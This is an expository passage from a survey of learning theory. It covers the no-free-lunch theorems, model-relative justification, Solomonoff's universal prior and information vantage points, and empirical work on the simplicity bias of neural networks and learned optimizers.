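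Wolpert showed that a regret guarantee doesn't make a method better on average, and that using the guarantee to choose a method requires either a prior or a decision rule that minimizes regret. Schurz showed that two methods can have the same average score even though one has a much smaller worst-case regret, and that this advantage requires no assumption about the world. These claims don't conflict, but Wolpert and Schurz still disagree about what counts as a justification, which no theorem about scores can settle.

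### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the dispute over priors starts from a mistaken picture of learning algorithms. The no-free-lunch theorems treat an algorithm as a rule that takes only data as input. Many standard algorithms also need a model, such as a class of candidate functions, which the user supplies for each problem and which contains the inductive bias. One can then ask whether the algorithm makes good use of the model it is given, without first asking whether the universe as a whole is suited to learning.

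This picture draws on a criticism of Hume by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A doctor and an astronomer can each rely on assumptions about their own subject.

Their main example is empirical risk minimization, which chooses the function in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Suppose the model contains $|F|$ functions and the $n$ training cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the test cases. The expected error rate is then higher than that of the best function in the model by at most

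$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 functions and 10,000 cases, this is about 1.9 percentage points. The opposite procedure, choosing the function with the most training errors, gets equally close to the worst function in the model. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee relative to the algorithms it chooses between, and anti-cross-validation approaches the worst of them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore consider it an "aberration" to say that the sensible and perverse procedures are equally justified.

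The guarantee holds for every distribution of the data, so it also holds on average under Wolpert's uniform prior, where both procedures have an average error of 1/2. Wolpert counts only errors outside the training set, while the guarantee counts all errors, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this often makes almost no difference. If each input consists of 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely and there are fewer than a million training cases, the two error rates differ by less than about one in a million.

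Both results can be true because, under the uniform prior, even the best function in the model does little better than guessing on average. In the example with 1,000 functions, the sensible procedure is within 1.9 points of the best function and still averages 50% errors, so the best function must average at least 48.1%. By the same reasoning, the worst function averages at most 51.9%, so the choice of function makes little difference on average. The perverse procedure can still win on particular targets, but only by a small margin when the sample is large enough for the guarantee to be tight.

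Regret bounds are also model-relative justifications, with the candidate pool in place of the model. They assume less, because the events don't have to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. Both still require a reason to think that the model or pool contains something that predicts well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this and warn of a regress, since the evidence for a model usually comes from earlier inductions with their own assumptions. *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-induction* (2022) describes the theorem as "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism". Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue instead that the theorem leaves Hume's original problem unchanged.

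Their distinction between algorithm and model works less well for deep learning. A large neural network can represent almost any continuous function, so the class of functions it could learn provides hardly any inductive bias. Many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent tends to find particular kinds of these solutions. The inductive bias therefore depends on how the training procedure and the network interact, and nobody has to specify it before training begins.

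## Learning a bias from experience, and the universal prior

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the no-free-lunch theorem also applies to learning how to learn. Although nobody has to specify a neural network's inductive bias in advance, a learner can't start with no bias at all and acquire a good one from experience. Someone who has solved many number puzzles, for instance, comes to expect that the next one will also have a neat rule, but experience can't be the original source of that expectation.

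### No free lunch for learning to learn

Suppose a learner works through $N$ problems in order. Each problem has its own target function, with $n$ inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and the learner sees each function in full before moving on. There are $k^n$ possible functions, so we can number them and describe the whole series by one larger function, which takes a problem's position in the series and returns the number of its target. Predicting the next target is then an ordinary learning problem with $N$ inputs and $k^n$ outputs, and the usual counting proof applies. After $m$ problems, $k^{(N-m)n}$ series fit everything seen so far. Any particular function comes next in a share

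$$\frac{k^{(N-m-1)n}}{k^{(N-m)n}} = \frac{1}{k^n}$$

of them.

Suppose the learner has solved a thousand problems, each with a target function from the integers mod 19 to themselves, and every target was a straight line. Only 361 of the $19^{19}$ possible functions are lines, so among all the series of targets that begin with those thousand, the next target is a line in about one in $5.5 \times 10^{21}$. Seeing part of the new target doesn't help the learner predict the rest, because the original no-free-lunch theorem applies to the unseen values.

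Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the result with a toy model of evolution. Each creature's genes determine a function on the numbers from 0 to 18. The population is infinite, so every function is present from the start and mutation is unnecessary. Every creature receives the same number each day, and it survives only if its function maps that number to itself. If the numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, every survivor's function maps each of those three to itself.

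If the initial population is a uniform sample of all functions, one creature in 19 survives the first day. After three days of selection, one in 6,859 remains, but the survivors are no better at new numbers. If the fourth day's number is new, only one in 19 of them survives it. Selection works here exactly as Bayes' rule does, with the initial population as the prior, so updating a uniform prior over functions never improves predictions for new numbers.

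A small initial bias changes this. Suppose one creature in a thousand starts with the function $f_1(x) = x$ and the others have functions sampled uniformly. About 5% of the population survives the first day. By the fourth day, creatures with $f_1$ make up 87% of the population, and about 88% of the population survives a new number. So experience can greatly strengthen an existing bias. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution began with such a bias, because molecules may have formed simple computing machines even in the primordial soup. Functions that small circuits can compute would then have been more common than patternless ones before selection began.

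### A mixture over all programs

If a learner must start with some bias, it could start with one that leaves out nothing a computer can do. Ray Solomonoff proposed this in 1964, and Leonid Levin later put the idea on a rigorous footing. Hutter's *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines the universal prior by imagining a universal computer, one that can run any program, whose program is a stream of fair coin flips. The prior probability of a sequence $x$ is the chance that the computer's output starts with $x$:

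$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $U$ is the computer, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the sum covers the programs whose output begins with $x$ and that have no unneeded final bits. A 20-bit program contributes $2^{-20}$ because that is the chance of getting exactly those bits from 20 fair coin flips.

After ten zeros, for example, the next event could be another zero or a one. If printing zeros forever takes a 20-bit program and printing ten zeros followed by ones takes 30 bits, the first program has 1,024 times the weight of the second. A predictor that considered only these two programs would give another zero a probability of 99.9%.

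One can also write the universal prior as a mixture of predictors. Each predictor $\nu_i$ that a program can compute has a starting weight $w_i$, which is larger if the program is shorter, and

$$M(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x),$$

where $\nu_i(x)$ is the probability that predictor $i$ gives to the whole sequence $x$. This is exponential weighting with an infinite candidate pool. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1.

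The $\log(1/w)$ bound for a method with starting weight $w$ also holds for this infinite pool, and its proof takes two lines. Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so $M(x) \ge w\,\nu(x)$ for any single predictor $\nu$ with weight $w$. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$\log\frac{1}{M(x)} \;\le\; \log\frac{1}{\nu(x)} + \log\frac{1}{w}.$$

The left side is the mixture's total log loss on $x$, and the first term on the right is the rival's. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds the rival's by at most $\log(1/w)$ on every sequence, of any length.

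Suppose the rival has a weight of $2^{-100}$, as a 100-bit program might. With logarithms to base 2, the mixture's total extra loss is at most 100 bits. Over a million events, that is at most 0.0001 bits per event. If the rival always predicts the actual event with certainty, its loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual event a probability of 1/2 or less, so this happens at most 100 times. However, the bound is consistent with the mixture doing no better than a coin flip on the first 100 events.

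The mixture also loses little more than the best possible predictor when there is no pattern. A predictor that always says 50% loses exactly one bit per event, and its program is short. If its weight is $2^{-10}$, the mixture loses at most $n + 10$ bits on any sequence of $n$ events. Averaged over all such sequences, no predictor can lose less than $n$ bits. So under the uniform prior of the no-free-lunch theorems, the mixture's bias adds at most ten bits to the expected loss, while on a patterned sequence it can reduce the loss by nearly one bit per event.

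### Information vantage points

The weights depend on program lengths, which depend on the programming language. A language could have a short command for "ten zeros, then ones" but require a long program to print zeros forever. One can describe any prior as a preference for simplicity by designing a code that gives its most probable sequences the shortest descriptions. An appeal to simplicity therefore explains nothing until someone specifies the language.

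Ebtekar and colleagues adapt Schurz's restriction to accessible methods. They measure how inaccessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest instructions for obtaining it, given everything the predictor already has, which they call its **information vantage point**. For example, the complete text of *Hamlet* specifies the play, and a compressed file does so more briefly. With an internet connection, a one-line download command is enough, and someone who knows the play needs only the title.

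More data doesn't always make information easier to find. Borges's imaginary Library of Babel contains every possible 410-page book, including one with next year's stock prices, but directions to that book would be as long as its text.

This gives a reason to prefer $f_1$ to $f_2$ in the 19-number example. From an ordinary programmer's point of view, a short program can select $f_1$ given only that 4 maps to 4. A program that selected $f_2$ before receiving all three observations would need extra code containing information equivalent to the missing observations.

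Formally, the vantage point consists of a universal computer and a record $q$, which any program can read. The record could hold the contents of a hard disk or a snapshot of the web, including interpreters for other languages. $M^q(x)$ is the chance that a random program with access to $q$ produces $x$. If a rival predictor has code $p$, the information that $p$ holds about the data beyond what is in $q$ is

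$$MI^q(p:x) = \log\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)},$$

where $M^{p,q}$ can read both. This is the number of bits of log loss that a universal predictor would save if it could also read the rival's code. Theorem 3 of the paper states that

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\le\; MI^q(p:x) + c,$$

where $L$ is total log loss, $\mu_p$ is the rival, and $c$ depends only on the computer. In words, a rival can beat the universal predictor only by as much as its code already reveals about the data, plus a constant.

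This holds because a universal predictor that can read $p$ can run it, so it does at most a constant worse than the rival. Giving it $q$ as well worsens its performance by at most another constant. So $M^{p,q}$ nearly matches the rival, and the gap between $M^{p,q}$ and $M^q$ is $MI^q(p:x)$ by definition.

This improves on the $\log(1/w)$ bound when a rival's code is long but irrelevant. Suppose a weather forecasting program includes a table of a million random bits. The program's weight might be around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, so the earlier bound would allow it to win by a million bits. The table almost certainly contains no information about the weather, so it doesn't loosen the new bound. If the program instead contains next year's rainfall records, it can win by a lot, and the new bound allows for that.

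Another theorem in the paper limits how anyone could obtain such a program. If a procedure with $r$ bits of code generates the rival, even with the help of random numbers, the rival's expected information about the data is at most $r$ bits plus a constant. The chance that the actual information exceeds this limit by 20 bits is less than one in a million. An engineer can therefore build all the data she has into a predictor, but has no way to create information about data she hasn't seen.

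### What the theorem does not promise

Like the bound for meta-induction, Theorem 3 doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* finds a more direct reason for optimism in the tendency of real data to have short descriptions. Its experiments used trained neural networks to compress the labels of many real datasets to well below the length that random labels would need. A theorem in the same paper shows that random labels are very unlikely to be this compressible. Given a million random labels from ten classes, almost certainly no classifier with a 10,000-bit description reduces the average log loss by more than about 0.3%.

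Ebtekar and colleagues accept that real data have such structure, but ask which language makes the descriptions short. They also object that their result about learning to learn leaves no support for expecting the next dataset to resemble earlier ones. They are right that the structure seen in past data can't justify a learner's first bias. But for anyone who already trusts induction at all, it is good evidence that a preference for short descriptions will keep working, and Theorem 3 provides no such evidence.

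The guarantee also covers only log loss, where a predictor can hedge by giving probabilities. The bound fails when the predictor must answer yes or no. On a sequence that contradicts its every answer, one of Schurz's two constant methods does much better than the predictor, although that method's tiny program contains almost no information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that no computer can construct such a sequence against $M^q$, so one is unlikely to arise naturally. They speculate that a modified bound might hold for other losses but haven't proved one.

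Finally, the guarantee depends on how the predictor uses past experience. Suppose it has seen a million zeros. If it treats the next event as a continuation of the same sequence, it becomes nearly certain of another zero. If the zeros are instead in the record $q$ and the predictor starts afresh, it must still give 1 a substantial probability, because its guarantee now compares it with methods judged only on the new events, including "always 1". Starting afresh gives a separate guarantee for each new task, but the bound on total regret grows with the number of tasks. Treating all tasks as one sequence gives a better bound on the total.

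### Search under the universal prior

A prior that works well for prediction may not work well for search. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) studied algorithms that search for a function's maximum when functions with shorter programs are more likely. Streeter's argument already implied that search algorithms don't all perform equally well under this prior. Everitt and colleagues proved that, once the set of points is large enough, some do better than others even when performance is measured only by how many points an algorithm checks before finding the maximum.

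The gains are small. Everitt and colleagues proved that, for any searcher a computer can run, the expected number of checks is at least a fixed fraction of the number of points. A short program can simulate the searcher on every possible function and output one where it finds the maximum last. That function's description is only slightly longer than the searcher's code, however many points there are, so its probability under the universal prior never falls below a fixed minimum. The expected number of checks is therefore at least that minimum probability times the number of points.

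Searchers with unlimited computing power face a similar limit. The universal prior gives a fixed share of its probability to functions that are 0 everywhere except for a single 1 at a random point. If there are a million points, finding the 1 takes about half a million checks on average. If these functions had 1% of the probability, every searcher would need at least 5,000 checks on average over the whole prior.

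These functions are easy to predict, since always predicting 0 is wrong at only one point. But a searcher needs to find that point, and the values elsewhere don't indicate where it is. A function with a short description can therefore still be hard to search. Everitt and colleagues conclude that search needs some other measure of difficulty, but they don't know what it should be.

They also warn against overinterpreting the lower bounds. For a searcher with 100 bits of code, the guaranteed fraction is on the order of $2^{-100}$, so the bound doesn't require even one check until there are about $10^{30}$ points. An average can also be misleading. With a million points, a searcher could finish within ten checks on 99% of problems and still average about 5,000 because of the other 1%. So the results exclude a search method whose average effort grows more slowly than the number of points, but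 they don't exclude one that is fast on nearly every problem people care about.

### The choice of language

The standard reply to the problem of language from defenders of the universal prior is that any universal computer can run programs written for another if it has a translator. Changing the language therefore changes program lengths by at most the length of the translator, which adds only a constant to the prediction bounds. But that constant can be large. With a 1,000-bit translator, the bound allows two versions of the universal prior to differ by 1,000 bits of loss, which is as much as a predictor that always gives each outcome a probability of 1/2 loses on 1,000 binary events.

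Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the reply fails for an agent that acts. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that applies a universal prior to its possible environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They constructed a "dogmatic" prior that gives half its weight to an environment where any departure from some fixed policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment looks exactly like an ordinary one, so the agent never finds evidence against it. The agent departs from the policy only if it expects almost no reward from following it.

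Suppose the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. The dogmatic agent will also get a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. But when the dogmatic prior is used only for prediction, and it gives an ordinary universal prior a weight of 1/200, the mixture bound implies that its total loss is less than eight bits higher than the ordinary prior's. A difference in language that barely affects a predictor can therefore make an agent perform badly forever.

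Leike and Hutter attribute this to a lack of exploration. Forcing the agent to explore can remove its dependence on the prior in the long run, but the agent must then take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural universal computer by ranking computers by how easily they simulate one another. It failed because no such stable ranking exists.

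In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that defenders of universal priors face a related problem in prediction. They can answer the worry that these priors depend on the choice of language by noting that different universal priors eventually agree, with probability 1, if a computable process generates the data. They can answer the worry that universal priors can't be computed by pointing to computable approximations. But these approximations don't always come to agree with one another, so defenders can't rely on both answers at once.

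Information vantage points avoid part of this dilemma because they don't require a language that is best for everyone. If a person's records make "green" easier to express than "grue", then "grue" is also harder to express for that person's rivals. This is a good answer to the question of which available method to use, but it gives no reason to think that emeralds will stay green. Someone whose records favored "grue" would have the same guarantee for the opposite prediction.

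### Is simplicity doing the work?

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts the common view that the universal prior vindicates Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. The proof of the mixture bound uses only the fact that every rival has a positive weight. The weights can be any computable list of positive numbers, and one can define the same family of priors without mentioning program length. The mixture is reliable in the long run because it includes every computable predictor, and the proof does not require calling any of them simple.

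The weights seem to matter little in the long run, but they matter a great deal before then. The mixture's total log loss can exceed that of a predictor with weight $2^{-20}$ by at most 20 bits, but for a predictor with weight $2^{-1{,}000}$ the excess can reach 1,000 bits. Since the weights must add up to at most 1, only a few predictors can have large ones. Program length is one way to choose those few, and it helps only if at least one of them predicts well.

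Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, raises a similar doubt about a different argument for simplicity, which relies on a theorem about how many examples a learner needs to be probably nearly right. Herrmann proves a very similar theorem which, on the same interpretation, would recommend the most complex hypotheses. The two classes of 361 functions that contained $f_1$ and $f_2$ show how this could happen, since a small class need not contain any simple functions. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends a qualified version of the argument, in which the reason to prefer a simpler class is that it has better learning guarantees. Those guarantees are relative to the class, so they don't show that the truth is simple.

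### What computing limits do to the guarantee

No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, because finding $M(x)$ would require knowing which programs eventually print $x$ and which run forever without printing it. A computer can approach $M(x)$ from below by running more programs for longer. But a prediction is the ratio of two such values, so its estimate can rise and fall, and there is no general way to tell when it is close to the true value.

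Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that the difficulty extends beyond Solomonoff's definition. Any predictor loses at least one bit per event on a sequence that always contradicts its predictions. If the predictor is computable, so is that sequence, and another program can predict the sequence perfectly. Hence no computable predictor has bounded regret against all computable predictors. Ebtekar and colleagues note that this other program takes about as long to run as the original predictor. Adding it to the mixture doesn't help, because another sequence contradicts the new mixture.

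A weaker guarantee still holds. A computer can run all programs in parallel, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of its length. This method competes with every program that is both short and fast, but it is slower than running that program alone by a factor that doubles with each bit. This factor is about a million for a 20-bit program and about $10^{30}$ for a 100-bit one.

Theorem 3 also ignores how long computations take. Suppose the data spell out a prime factor of a known 600-digit number, and a rival's code contains that factor. A short program can find the factor by trying every possible divisor, so the rival has almost no information that a predictor with unlimited computing time lacks. A learner without the time to factor the number could lose about a thousand bits. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a learner with limited computing time can match a rival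 that has already done the computation. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out this trade-off between time and data.

The mixture bound still applies to any list of programs that a real predictor has time to run. With a million equally weighted programs, the predictor's extra log loss compared with the best of them is at most 20 bits. But this is ordinary meta-induction, and the choice of programs and time limits is an inductive bias. Sterkenburg adds that the advice to approximate the universal prior is nearly empty, because any computable predictor counts as an early approximation of some version of it. Ebtekar and colleagues cite early evidence that neural networks roughly approximate universal induction. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to ask which patterns a network favors and which kinds of data that preference suits.

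## The built-in bias of neural networks

A neural network has a simplicity bias before training. Many different parameter settings compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have more of these settings than complex ones.

A uniform prior over a network's parameters is not a uniform prior over functions, even when the network has a single neuron. Suppose the neuron multiplies its input $x$ by $b$, replaces a negative result with zero and multiplies what is left by $a$. If $a$ and $b$ can each be $-1$, 0 or 1, there are nine settings. Five of them contain a zero, so they output 0 for every input, and the other four compute four different functions. A setting picked uniformly at random therefore gives the constant function with probability 5/9 and each of the others with probability 1/9.

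*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect with an analogy to programs. A computer reads files of exactly 1,000 bits and ignores everything after the first "END" marker. If a program takes 50 bits, including the marker, the other 950 bits can be anything, so a random file runs it with probability $2^{-50}$. For a 100-bit program the probability is $2^{-100}$. This weighting is very close to the universal prior, although no preference for short programs was specified. The effect depends on the file format. If every file had to end at its marker, and all such files were equally likely, short programs would have no advantage.

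A function's **parameter-space volume** is the share of parameter settings that compute it. The analogy makes it plausible that simple functions have large volumes in real networks, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

### Boolean functions of seven inputs

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured these volumes for functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a string of 128 bits, and there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Their main network had ten layers of 40 neurons, which is provably enough to compute all of them.

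They drew the network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never come up twice. They measured complexity with a Lempel-Ziv compressor, which shortens a string by finding repeated patterns, like a zip program. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

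Earlier studies had found similar biases but could not change them much, so some other property might have explained the networks' success. Mingard and colleagues weakened the simplicity bias in networks whose neurons use the S-shaped tanh function by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. The same change has almost no effect on networks with the more common ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero.

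They then trained the tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. The strongly biased network predicted simple targets well. The weakly biased one did much worse on them, and both did badly on the most complex targets. Across 1,000 training runs per target, the strongly biased network usually learned a function simpler than the target, and the weakly biased one usually learned a more complex one. Averaged over all targets, the two networks and the random learner would perform equally well, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires.

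It may seem strange that the weakly biased network did so poorly, since its simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. The trouble is that complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If the probability of each one falls as $2^{-\alpha K}$, the total probability of that level of complexity is proportional to

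$$2^K \cdot 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the two effects cancel and every complexity level is equally likely, which is close to what Mingard and colleagues found for the strongly biased network. With a modestly weaker bias, $\alpha = 0.8$, functions of complexity 100 would together be 65,536 times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

Widening the initial weights could also have harmed training in some way unrelated to simplicity. To check, Mingard and colleagues used a method that didn't involve gradient descent to predict the results of training. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that its most accurate functions would fit the training data. The predictions closely matched the complexities of the functions that the networks learned, which suggests that the prior explains most of the difference.

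They saw the same pattern on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Networks with wider initial weights made more errors, but their disadvantage on MNIST shrank when the researchers made the target more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the labels. These systems were too large for the researchers to make the full prediction.

In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee called the seven-input setting "extremely unrealistic" and doubted that it supported such a general title. Mingard and colleagues replied that larger networks, including the infinite-width limit, gave very similar results, and compared their approach to physicists' simplified models of magnetism. This is a good answer about network size but is less informative about modern language models, and Mingard and colleagues themselves suspect that much of the progress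 in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that the optimizer adds.

### How compressible are real data?

A simplicity bias helps only if the targets people care about are simple. Micah Goldblum and colleagues had tested whether they are a year earlier in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of data, written $K$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. No program can compute it in general, but the size of any compressed file that unpacks to the data gives an upper limit.

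The networks they used to compress real labels provide such limits. Someone who has a dataset's inputs $X$ and the trained network needs only a short file of corrections to recover the labels $Y$ exactly, because a label to which the network gave probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Up to small terms,

$$K(Y \mid X) \;\le\; \sum_i \log_2\frac{1}{p(y_i \mid x_i)} + K(p),$$

where $K(p)$ is the size of the compressed network and the code that runs it. For example, the labels of 50,000 photographs in ten classes take about 166,000 bits to write out directly. If a network gives every correct label a probability of 1/2, the corrections take 50,000 bits. If the network and its code take another 60,000, the total is 110,000, about a third less.

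Goldblum and colleagues also arranged the columns of tables, such as records of airline delays, as the pixels of an image and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well, even though they are built to exploit patterns among neighboring pixels, which are meaningless in this data. A theoretical upper limit on their error, calculated from their compressed size, was close to the actual error. This shows that a simple solution exists and generalizes, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary training tends to find such solutions, because the limit applies to networks that have already been compressed.

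Their experiments with language models tested the preference more directly. They generated number sequences from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position $i$ by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, the formula $(2+i) \times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and the largest version assigned simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

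GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models with random parameters. They measured the complexity of a ten-bit sequence by the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Only 10 of the 1,024 possible sequences can be made by repeating a block of three bits or fewer, but the untrained models produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones. Training made the preference stronger. This measure captures only repetition, however, so the result doesn't show that the models prefer short programs in general.

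Ebtekar and colleagues ask of this work, "low complexity relative to what?" The question is fair, because the measure of complexity varies between experiments. The experiments on Boolean functions use a compressor, those on GPT-3 use the size of a formula, and those on GPT-2 use the length of a repeated block. There is a better answer for the results on real labels, whose totals include the code for the network and the decompressor, so the labels are simple relative to an ordinary programming language.

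### Narrow networks and small circuits

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that parameter-space volume can be enough for a network to generalize well. They consider a learner that draws random networks until one fits all the training data, a procedure known as guess and check. They assume that some narrow network, called the teacher, gives the correct yes-or-no label for every input.

If a random network computes the teacher's function with probability $\tilde p$, the learner needs about $1/\tilde p$ draws to find one that does. In effect it chooses from a list of about $1/\tilde p$ functions drawn up before it saw the data, and learning from a list of that length takes a number of examples proportional to its logarithm. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's error rate is below $\varepsilon$ once it has more than

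$$\frac{\ln(1/\tilde p) + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples.

Counting the parameters that must have particular values gives a bound on $\tilde p$. Suppose the network has ten inputs, a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and one output, while the teacher needs only five hidden neurons. Five of the 1,000 neurons must match the teacher's, which fixes 55 parameters. The output layer must match the teacher's five weights and constant and set the other 995 weights to zero, which fixes 1,001 more. The remaining 10,945 parameters can have any value because they feed neurons whose output weights are zero. If each parameter has 16 possible values, about 59,000 examples are enough for an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. The same guarantee would require about 670,000 examples if the bound counted all 12,001 parameters.

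The counting argument requires that parameters take a limited number of values, including zero, and that an inactive neuron outputs zero. For two-layer networks with continuous parameters, Buzaglo and colleagues replace the first condition with the assumption that no training example lies too close to the teacher's decision boundaries. This version gave no better bound on generic data. It is also hard to check whether a narrow teacher exists. Accounting for the 25% error of ResNet-50, a standard image network, would require a perfect teacher a twentieth as wide, with about 159,000 parameters, and nobody knows whether there is one.

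Guess and check is too slow for all but tiny datasets, so engineers use gradient descent. The theorem implies that, with enough data, networks that fit the examples but generalize badly occupy an exponentially small share of the volume. Gradient descent would generalize badly only if it were biased toward that small share. Buzaglo and colleagues leave open when this happens.

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, connects networks to circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates. The networks are residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to the output of the one before. Jacot begins with a measure that weights each parameter $\theta_i$ by its influence on the network's function $f_\theta$:

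$$R_{\text{lin}}(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i| \left\| \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta_i} \right\|.$$

If this total is small, one can randomly delete all but about $R_{\text{lin}}^2/\varepsilon^2$ of the connections and change the output by only about $\varepsilon$, leaving a small circuit. The theorem uses a more complicated version of the measure and also shows the converse, that small circuits can be turned into networks with a low total.

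Translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so if the best circuit has 1,000 gates, minimizing Jacot's measure guarantees only one with about a million, even ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes that the networks can be as large as necessary and that the function has no sudden jumps. It concerns functions that are hard to approximate, where halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. Adding two such functions together doesn't require a disproportionately large circuit, which gives some hope that gradient descent could find a near-minimal circuit, though proving this is a goal for future work.

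### Four kinds of simplicity

These results concern different quantities that people often call simplicity. A short program takes few bits to write down. A small circuit has few gates, including separate gates for each repetition of a step. A low parameter norm means that the network's weights are small overall. A low running time means that the computation takes few steps from input to answer.

Suppose the inputs are 20-bit numbers, and the training data contain 1,000 inputs with the answer 1 and 1,000 with the answer 0. One solution that fits the data, the loop, scrambles the input 150 times with a fixed rule of 100 gates and returns the last bit. Another, the list, stores the 1,000 inputs whose answer is 1 and returns 0 for everything else. The table gives rough figures for a straightforward version of each.

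| Measure | Loop | List | Simpler solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | 500 bits | 20,000 bits | Loop |
| Circuit size | 15,000 gates | 20,000 gates | Loop |
| Parameter norm (sum of absolute weights) | 45,000 | 30,000 | List |
| Running time | 15,000 steps | 200 steps | List |

The rankings also depend on the number of repetitions and on whether the network can reuse weights. With a million repetitions instead of 150, the loop would need 100 million gates, so the list would have the smaller circuit. The loop's program would hardly grow. If the network could reuse one set of weights for every repetition, the loop's parameter norm would fall to about 300, well below the list's.

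The Lempel-Ziv measure would score the list as simpler than the loop. It compresses the function's million or so outputs, which are nearly all zeros for the list and look random for the loop, and it cannot find the short rule that generates the loop's outputs. The experiments on Boolean functions are therefore good evidence that networks are biased toward functions with visible patterns in their outputs, but much weaker evidence that they are biased toward short programs.

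The difference matters for generalization, because if the true rule is the loop, the list gets about half of all new inputs wrong. It also affects whether simplicity favors internal search, since a search procedure can be short to write down but slow to run.

### Which kind does gradient descent follow?

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as an open question which measure best describes the built-in bias of neural networks. Candidates include Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size and weight norm. Researchers have described the bias of training precisely only in very specific settings. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggest that, in small networks, gradient descent mostly finds functions that occupy a large volume of parameter space. This volume is related to all the other measures but is not the same as any of them.

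*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimizing the ordinary weight norm is already a strong preference for short programs. This would be important because engineers often add a penalty for large weights during training. But a theorem about the network with the smallest norm applies to practice only if training gets close to that network. Ebtekar and colleagues likewise note that it is unclear whether practical optimizers minimize Jacot's measure.

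One could instead train networks to have short descriptions. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some training objectives for transformers have guarantees like those of Kolmogorov complexity. It also explains why progress has been slow. Counting the bits in a program is easy, but it is less clear how to measure the complexity of the function a network computes.

Running time is different because the architecture limits it directly. A transformer does a bounded amount of computation for each piece of text it reads or writes. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this keeps transformers from running many short algorithms that would generalize well, and cite work where transformers learned shortcuts that failed on new cases. A transformer with too few layers to run the loop in one pass would have to learn something else that fits the data, perhaps something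 like the list. Writing out intermediate steps lets it compute for longer, but the steps must fit in its context, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once.

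## Trained optimizers and in-context learners: how far they generalize

Engineers can train an optimizer on many problems to give it a bias toward problems of that kind, in addition to the bias its architecture provides. Past tasks alone can't justify the new bias, and losses elsewhere must offset any gain over a rival on the training problems. Experiments are needed to find out whether those losses fall on problems that people actually have, and researchers have run them on both trained update rules and models that learn from their prompts.

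### The inner and outer loops

Training an update rule involves two nested loops. In the inner loop, the rule trains an ordinary network. At each step it receives the gradient $g_t$, often with extras such as averages of earlier gradients, and changes the network's parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - U(g_t, \ldots; \phi).$$

In gradient descent, $U$ is the gradient times a step size, while in a learned optimizer it is a small neural network with its own parameters $\phi$. The outer loop adjusts $\phi$ to reduce either the average loss during an inner run or the loss at the end.

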